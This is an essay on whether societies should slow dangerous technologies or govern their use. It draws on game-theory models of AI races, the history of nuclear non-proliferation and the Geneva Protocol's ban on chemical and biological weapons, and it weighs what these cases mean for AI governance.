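# Slowing Dangerous Technologies or Governing Their Use: What the Record Shows and What It Means for AI

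## Two strategies: restricting development and governing use

Societies can deal with a technology they consider dangerous by restraining its development or governing its use. Development restraint means slowing, limiting or stopping research, building or production. Use governance means letting the technology exist while shaping who may use it, for what purposes, and with what safeguards and defences. Access restriction falls between the two, because someone builds the technology but only chosen users receive it. Governments have tried all three approaches, on nuclear weapons, pathogens and encryption software among other things, and now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the argument over AI is about whether restraint is realistic while rivals compete and knowledge spreads.

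Ordinary life has examples of each. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, which was development restraint, though hardly for safety. *Differential Technology Development*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, traces the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. Cars fall under use governance. States license drivers, set speed limits and require seat belts, while factories continue to build cars. Prescription medicines are an example of access restriction, since companies make them in bulk but pharmacists dispense them only to people with a doctor's prescription.

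The two strategies overlap, since a rule on use can also restrict an industry's growth. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of a US-oriented market.

Restriction is also quite ordinary. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, notes that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every US state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. This is good evidence that governments are willing to impede technology. It is weaker evidence that they can do so when facing a foreign rival, because licensing hairdressers gives no other country an advantage.

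### Competition

Competitive pressure is the incentive to keep developing a technology because stopping would give an advantage to rivals who continue. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this description can make the AI race look harder to stop than it is.

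Carlsmith imagines two countries, each of which can rush to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) or go slowly. One country estimates that if it builds first, there is a 50% risk of human extinction, and if humanity survives, it will set the terms of the world order. If its rival builds first, it estimates the risk at 60%, with the rival setting the terms if humanity survives. If neither rushes, it expects the eventual risk to fall to 10% and the resulting world order to be worse than one on its own terms but better than one on its rival's.

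To get a decision out of these probabilities, value extinction at 0, the country's own order at 1, a shared order at m and the rival's order at r, where r is smaller than m and m is smaller than 1. If both rush, assume that one of them wins and that the winner's risk applies. The country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.9m | 0.4r |
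| Country rushes | 0.5 | between 0.4r and 0.5, depending on its chance of winning |

If the rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 0.9m and rushing is worth 0.5, so the country does better by going slowly when m is above about 0.56. If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth 0.4r, which is always less than 0.4. Rushing gives the country at least a chance at the 0.5, so it rushes.

When m is above 0.56, each country wants to do whatever the other does, as long as the rival's view of the situation mirrors its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up. The game has two outcomes, one where both countries slow down and one where both rush, that are stable because neither country can gain by changing course alone.

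When m is below 0.56, rushing is a country's better choice whatever its rival does. If both countries would still prefer that both go slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At even odds of winning, mutual rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2r, so a country that puts no value on its rival's order (r = 0) faces the dilemma when m is between about 0.28 and 0.56. Below about 0.28, the country prefers the race and would reject a treaty even if everyone complied.

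If a country values the shared order exactly halfway between its own and its rival's, m passes 0.56 once r passes about 0.11. The stag hunt would then turn into a prisoner's dilemma only if a government regarded life under its rival as scarcely better than extinction. That is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumption that going slowly reduces the risk to 10%. If going slowly only reduced it to 40%, m would have to exceed 0.83 for the game to remain a stag hunt. Slowing down therefore does little to change the game unless someone uses the extra time to make the technology safer.

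The choice also depends on how much a country trusts its rival. If r is 0.4 and m is 0.7, again with even odds if both rush, staying slow beats rushing only if the country thinks the chance that its rival will stay slow is above roughly 57%. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply, is therefore very important. This reasoning also assumes that the players believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that one who doesn't may rush regardless and may not even want an agreement. A country that puts the risk at 5% if it builds first and 1% if nobody rushes will stay slow only if m is above 0.96.

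Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In its arms race, a side loses one unit by building weapons and takes the other side's ten if it ends up with more of them. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a chance that building by either side destroys everything, in which case each side loses ten. At a 50% chance, a side can expect −1 if it builds alone and 0 if neither builds. If its rival builds, it can expect −6 by building and −10 by abstaining, so each side again wants to copy the other. Below 45%, the payoffs still give a plain arms race, and above 90% neither side should build, whatever the other does. Grace invented these payoffs for illustration, so the thresholds are only illustrative.

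Another of Grace's models casts some doubt on the right-hand column of the table. In it, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals don't match its makers', has a 7% chance of causing doom. If the opponent puts no effort into safety, a side still does best by putting all of its own into safety, because that brings the opponent halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Real rivals, however, might not use each other's safety research.

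One developer can also hold back alone, by using its lead to do safety work or by leaving the race. Carlsmith sees the appeal, since nobody else has to agree, but the extra time for safety work lasts only as long as the lead, and the developers who stay in the race remain as dangerous as before. Within a country, a government can bind all the companies at once. No equivalent authority exists between countries, where Carlsmith thinks the problem is harder.

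### Diffusion

Even two rivals who trust each other cannot hold a technology back for long if twenty others can build it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors as knowledge travels and costs fall. It happens because copying is cheaper than inventing. An inventor pays for every failed approach without knowing whether any will work. A copier knows that one does, may have a published design to follow, can hire experienced people, and buys parts that a growing industry has made cheaper. In Sandberg's example, the price of solar modules has dropped about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so a buyer who arrives ten doublings later pays roughly a tenth of the early price and bears none of the early losses.

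Secrecy is of limited help, partly because people must recognise what is worth keeping secret. In the 1960s Soviet officials told Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired (2000) that uranium and plutonium need mining and refining, whereas ideas "can be freely copied". If a technology depends on a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that few suppliers hold, governments can control that step even after the knowledge is out.

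Sandberg describes the "unilateralist curse", which arises when a single actor is enough to cause a harmful result and well-meaning actors each judge for themselves whether to go ahead. As the number of actors grows, the chance that at least one misjudges approaches certainty. If each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one will misjudge is about 40% with ten actors and about 92% with fifty.

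### Arguments about whether anyone can steer technology

David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) gave the best-known reason for pessimism. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they do, the technology is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that controlling it is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). This dilemma troubles both strategies, since restraint usually has to come early, on thin evidence, and rules on use tend to come late, against the resistance of companies and customers who have come to depend on the technology. Collingridge advised spending less effort on forecasting and more on keeping technologies easy to correct.

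The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that Collingridge's dilemma is real but argues that history refutes the extreme version of it. New technologies often cause harm in old, well-understood ways, such as through combustion fumes or toxic waste. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road but later cleaned them up. Estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired power fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of the dilemma, has proved far safer than its critics in the 1970s expected, because a few competent operators could build redundant safeguards into a small number of plants.

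According to the same article, control goes badly when a risk causes harm in a new way, when the risk depends on how people respond to an invention, or when the capability is diffuse and hard to define. All three conditions apply to AI to a considerable degree, so the successes with cars and coal are less reassuring for AI than they first appear.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a more sweeping claim, the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting one line of research only delays the result, because general progress eventually makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could fail, because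 some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do.

Even if Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, it sets no date for any technology, and he adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. The order in which technologies arrive still matters, as do the laws and institutions in place when they do. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but nobody had built most of the machine until 1991. A delay that long would satisfy almost any advocate of restraint. Grace complains that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any pause that cannot last forever as worthless, and a careless reading of the conjecture encourages this.

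Joy's essay drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Joy worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious release could spread without limit. Joy expected defences to arrive too late and thought some would be as dangerous as the threat. A nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, for example, might attack the biosphere itself. Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, Joy cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which were hard to create but would then have been easy for others to duplicate. Joy acknowledged that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, and that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons,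 were mostly commercial.

In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared much of the worry but opposed giving up broad fields. Kurzweil argued that doing so would mean cancelling treatments for cancer and would push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as continuing nanotechnology but refusing to build anything that can replicate itself in a natural environment. Everything else would be subject to oversight and technical defences, modelled on the response to computer viruses, whose damage Kurzweil put at under a tenth of 1% of the benefit of computers.

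The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks, because computer users recover from an infection and patch the hole. Kurzweil answers that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat, but they could do so only if the first outbreak left them able to. His argument that bans drive work underground is stronger, though it holds for only some technologies. Sandberg observes that bans on recreational drugs left production and use widespread but drastically cut scientific research on the same substances. Researchers mostly work in the open and want to obey the law, so a ban can stop most of the work on a technology that needs large laboratories. Kurzweil is right about technologies that people can develop in a kitchen, where work could continue in secret.

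In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of Berkeley argued that Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. They recalled that futurists of the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island then drastically slowed nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them. Brown and Duguid were calm partly because they believed computers were about as far as ever from the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That belief now looks wrong, but their point about social forces does not depend on it. However, much of the resistance to nuclear power came after accidents that people could see and survive.

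Differential technology development tries to avoid this dispute by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom first articulated the idea, and Sandberg defines it as a principle: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." In practice this means delaying technologies that add risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The helpful technology may modify the dangerous one (locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon), protect people from it (airbags) or replace it (substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals). Sandberg emphasises speeding up helpful technologies, since researchers welcome new funding and resist cuts. The unilateralist curse also becomes an advantage here, because a single funder who sees the value of a protective technology is enough to get it started.

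It is hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. Sandberg thinks the principle works best for simple technologies that act directly on a known problem, and worst for general-purpose ones with many indirect effects. For AI, he favours developing ways to make systems safe before ways to make them powerful. This requires someone to tell the two apart, and safety research often needs capable models to work on.

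### What researchers have made of the record

The arguments so far are mostly about what should happen in principle, but several researchers have examined the historical record. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a list of about 160 candidate "paths untaken", many of which still need further analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes long delays that nobody planned. English investors, for example, ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases involved a decision. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

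Grace's essay contains a shorter list of technologies with obvious economic value that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nearly all countries have refrained from human cloning without signing an agreement with one another. Grace also points to technologies that were slow to develop even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. This suggests that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume.

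AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test. A case counts only if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms to others. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The value forgone was plausibly hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where enforceable regulation backed them. Blocking deployment also slowed development. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies learned from building them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced the number built, which limited further learning.

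The obvious objection to all these lists is that many of the "restrained" technologies worked poorly or attracted little demand. Maas mentions the unmanly image of electric cars, which lost out in the early twentieth century, but their batteries were also poor. A 1977 treaty bans military weather modification, which has never worked reliably. Sandberg attributes the success of the bans on human cloning to very low demand. Korzekwa's main doubt is related. Society would have gained from more nuclear power or faster vaccine trials, but it is unclear whether any particular company could have profited from them, and a company that stands to earn little is not resisting much temptation by holding back.

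Maas responds in a Verfassungsblog essay that the bias runs the other way. Weapons that were built and treaties that failed are well remembered, while projects abandoned at the planning stage leave little or no trace. Historians who do find one tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that some projects ended because their backers thought them unworkable or too expensive. Others ended because of infighting or diplomatic haggling, and a few because of treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk.

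This reply is fair but limited. If the lists miss forgotten cases of restraint, they also miss forgotten duds, and nobody knows how many technologies people were tempted to pursue, so a count of 160 cannot be turned into a success rate. Maas also warns against applying the history directly to AI. Restraint came more easily in the past where a technology needed long development with no profitable product along the way, where a single institution owned the work, or where the public disliked the idea. AI has many developers, and they have products to sell at every stage.

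The lists can suggest which details matter. Looking over some twenty bans and controls, Sandberg finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decisions. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply and out of sight, when many people want it badly, or when many parties have a say. None was completely effective. Judging any single attempt therefore means asking whether it restricted knowledge, materials, production or use, who wanted to evade it, how much they stood to gain, and whether anyone could see them doing it. It also means asking how much delay or avoided harm the restriction achieved beyond what rules on use alone would have.

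## Nuclear weapons: slowing their spread by controlling materials

Governments tried and failed to prevent a nuclear arms race. They later had much more success keeping the bomb from spreading to more countries by controlling the materials used to make it.

### The attempt to prevent an arms race

In September 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, two senior US science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the proposals that followed. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, written for the State Department by consultants who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants doubted that inspections alone could stop countries from cheating, so they wanted a United Nations agency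 to own the world's uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, and to have a monopoly on all work with military applications. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the agency. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would get them all if the scheme collapsed.

This would have made cheating easier to spot. If no country may run a plant that makes bomb material, inspectors who find one do not have to work out what it is for.

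Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, presented a tougher version in June 1946. He added punishments for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and barred the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing them. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history, the original report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

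That order gave the Soviet Union good reason to refuse. It would have had to reveal its secrets at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could withdraw before then with little to lose. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first, with all countries destroying their atomic weapons within three months and punishing violators under their own laws. The United States, the only country with any such weapons to destroy, rejected this.

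A better sequence probably would not have saved the talks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, reports that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification at all. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail, and that by mid-1946 the Americans were continuing them only for propaganda.

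In the previous section's game-theory models, the two rivals are equals. But in 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so an agreement that began with inspection would have preserved the American lead, and one that began with disarmament would have erased it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

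### Why bomb material is a chokepoint

In a fission bomb, neutrons split atomic nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Natural uranium cannot sustain this explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which neutrons of any energy can split. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which only fast neutrons can split and which absorbs many slower ones.

A country can make material for a bomb by enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, usually to about 90%. Or it can put uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which also works well in bombs. The country must then extract the plutonium from the used fuel, a chemical process called reprocessing.

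Both routes require large industrial facilities. The two kinds of uranium are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by only about 1%, so each machine separates them only slightly, and a plant needs hundreds or thousands of machines in sequence. Even a perfect plant would have to process about 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium to collect 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Used reactor fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely, from behind thick shielding.

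Reactors also give off heat that satellites can detect, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that can reveal the work. Enrichment is easier to hide. The wartime American plants were enormous, but modern gas centrifuges fit in an ordinary industrial building and use little power. Inspectors can find stray particles of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces, but they need to know which building to visit.

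Lack of knowledge is a much weaker barrier to building a bomb than lack of material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret information to design a bomb. They produced a workable design in about three years, though they would still have needed plutonium to build it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, organises its inspections around this material. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", allowing for manufacturing losses. It also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

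| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

IAEA inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material between visits unnoticed. Some experts think the amounts that count as significant are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms. The threshold is partly a budget decision because, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adopting the 4-kilogram figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often,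 and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections.

Control of nuclear materials combines a treaty, inspections and limits on exports. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. These members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations by counting fuel, installing cameras and seals, and taking samples. These checks are called safeguards. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, agree not to sell sensitive equipment and materials to countries other than the five nuclear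 powers recognised by the treaty unless the buyer accepts safeguards.

Inspection coverage varies by country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA checks only particular facilities and materials there. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, at selected sites. The treaty lets any member enrich uranium for power stations, so a country can legally do most of the work needed to make a bomb and then withdraw with three months' notice.

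### How far the bomb spread

In *The President's News Conference*, US president John F. Kennedy (1963) feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By 1975 there were six, counting Israel, plus India, which had tested a device in 1974. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

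Kennedy was defending talks on a nuclear test ban when he warned of 25 nuclear-armed countries, and he said this would happen "unless we are successful". Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The gap between 25 and nine may therefore be a poor measure of what non-proliferation achieved, though it is often used as one.

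The number of abandoned programmes is better evidence, though the count depends on how much work qualifies as a programme. Broad lists include about thirty countries that at least explored building a bomb. Ten built one and about twenty stopped short, including Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina. One of the ten, South Africa, made six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. No great power has disarmed, which fits the argument that great powers give up only weapons they can replace.

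Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop the superpowers from building more. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to an estimated 12,187 by January 2026, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled old weapons after the Cold War. The 2026 total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The decline may be over, since Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 9,745 warheads are available for use, about 130 more than a year earlier.

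The controls have also failed outright several times. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response, but in 2008 they exempted India from their main rule.

Pakistan got around the chokepoint by copying European centrifuge designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took the designs home in the 1970s and bought many of the parts from European firms. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, until Western governments exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Most nuclear states have had help from abroad. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts only the United States and France as having developed the bomb independently.

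North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Verification had worked, but no country was willing to go to war over the result. North Korea froze its reactor in 1994 in return for aid, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. SIPRI estimates that it now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

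### Why it spread slowly

Supply controls cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries that could build a bomb have not. Japan and Germany have the industry and the engineers, but they also have a promise of American protection, which makes a bomb of their own less valuable. American pressure stopped other allies, including South Korea, which gave up its programme in the 1970s. But alliances don't explain every case, since Britain and France built bombs as NATO members, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes without belonging to any alliance.

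Looking only at countries that were sanctioned understates how well sanctions work. It includes Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs anyway, but leaves out governments that dropped their programmes because they feared sanctions.

Most countries never began a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb is expensive and alarms neighbouring countries, and a government that feels safe has little use for one. South Africa disarmed as the war in Angola, where its troops had been fighting, wound down and its white-minority government prepared to give up power. No export rule could have brought about those changes. But whether a country wants a bomb also depends partly on the controls. Argentina and Brazil had much less reason to compete once each let the other inspect its nuclear plants.

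Export controls probably mattered most for determined countries with weak industries. Iraq worked on a bomb through the 1980s without finishing one, and Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan but never built a working plant. The most plausible reading is that countries wanted a bomb or not for political reasons, and that controls on materials determined how long it took those that persisted. The delay was valuable because governments often changed their minds or lost power before they finished.

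### Governing the use of nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, partly because of deterrence. From the 1960s each superpower could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Deterrence explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or Britain against Argentina in 1982, since neither enemy had any. Many scholars credit a norm of treating nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons. Sceptics answer that these wars offered few suitable targets and that North Vietnam was backed by nuclear-armed states.

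Luck has also helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer objected. The norm against using nuclear weapons has never been tested in a world of 25 nuclear powers, because the controls on materials prevented one. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. A single failure of deterrence could kill many millions of people, while each failure of the material controls has so far added one more nuclear-armed country.

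Test bans fall between restraint and use governance, since a country that cannot test has trouble improving its designs. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests never took effect, yet in the two decades after 1998 only North Korea tested. AI Impacts says test bans probably helped limit the power of the weapons, noting that the largest explosion was in 1961. Accurate missiles also made giant warheads unnecessary.

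The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also agreed to limit the weapons they kept ready. The last such treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. They did not agree on a replacement in that time. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*,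 2026).

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept equal limits. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the other two. As in 1946, the country that is behind sees a freeze as a way to keep it behind. SIPRI expects both American and Russian deployments to rise.

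### How far the nuclear case carries over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works compare AI to nuclear technology because both are dual-use, could change the balance of power and might cause global harm.

Many of these authors discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most also stress the idea's limits. The IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, and software changes faster and is harder to track than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. AI's dangers also haven't produced the kind of agreement that followed Hiroshima. The nearest equivalent to bomb material is the advanced computer chip, and Mauricio Baker argues that verification could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. But chips give off no radiation for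 inspectors to detect, and once a developer releases a trained model, others can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues draw on deterrence, suggesting that rival powers could discourage one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence with threats to sabotage the AI infrastructure needed for it. This would use deterrence to restrain development, whereas nuclear deterrence restrains the use of warheads and has not stopped states from building more.

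The failures may be more instructive than the successes. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop further spread. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He therefore warns AI developers against postponing safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because they would have little time before rivals caught up.

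Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are reasonable grounds for studying the history, but they do not show that controls like those on plutonium would work on AI. AI mostly lacks the features that made those controls work: a scarce material, few builders and weak demand.

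Zaidi and Dafoe add another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which would remain even if inspectors could see everything. A country that can retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from additional warheads, so it can accept a limit without giving up much. They don't think the strategic value of AI levels off in this way, so a country that agreed to stop at a given level of AI would give up much more.

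## Chemical and biological weapons: banning use, then production

Bomb-grade uranium is scarce and hard to make, but factories make poison gas from ordinary industrial chemicals, and germs multiply by themselves. Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1925 and their production only decades later, so their history allows an unusually direct comparison between governing a technology's use and restraining its development.

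### Why governments banned only use at first

Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War. Diplomats who wanted to outlaw it afterwards considered restricting production and concluded that it could not be done. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) traces this argument through League of Nations records. In 1920 a League commission of military officers advised that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that banning laboratory research was out of the question. A committee of the great powers reached much the same conclusion in Washington in 1922, because several war gases had large and growing civilian uses. The British politician Lord Robert Cecil suggested asking scientists to publish whatever they discovered about poison gas so that no country could surprise another, but the League's advisers could not think of a way to persuade scientists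 to do this.

At a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in May 1925, the United States proposed banning exports of gas intended for war. Delegates struggled to define which gases the ban would cover. They also saw that it would stop countries without a chemical industry from buying gas but leave the others free to make their own. Italy's delegate argued that stopping the trade made sense only if every state first gave up chemical warfare. The conference therefore wrote a separate agreement banning use, the Geneva Protocol, which was barely a page long. Poland insisted that it also cover germ weapons, warning that a country could make them more cheaply than gas and in complete secrecy.

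The parties to the Protocol promise not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare", but only "as between themselves", according to NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*. The Protocol does not protect countries that have not joined, and it does not restrict making or storing the weapons. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy or its allies used them first, so in practice the Protocol banned only first use.

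### How well the ban on use held

Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Protocol when Italian aircraft began attacking Ethiopians with mustard gas in December 1935. Japan used gas in China from 1937 and also spread plague there. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, so it violated the norm but was not yet legally bound. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with similar weapons.

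In the Second World War the European powers had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield, although the Nazi state murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. The simplest explanation is deterrence. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, says the Allies were always going to use gas only if the enemy used it first. In May 1942 Winston Churchill threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* recounts that he had no moral scruples about gas and privately compared changing attitudes to it with changes in the length of skirts.

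There were practical obstacles too. Many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to be fired or dropped when the war began, according to *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000). Raw materials then ran short, and conventional fighting was going well enough without gas.

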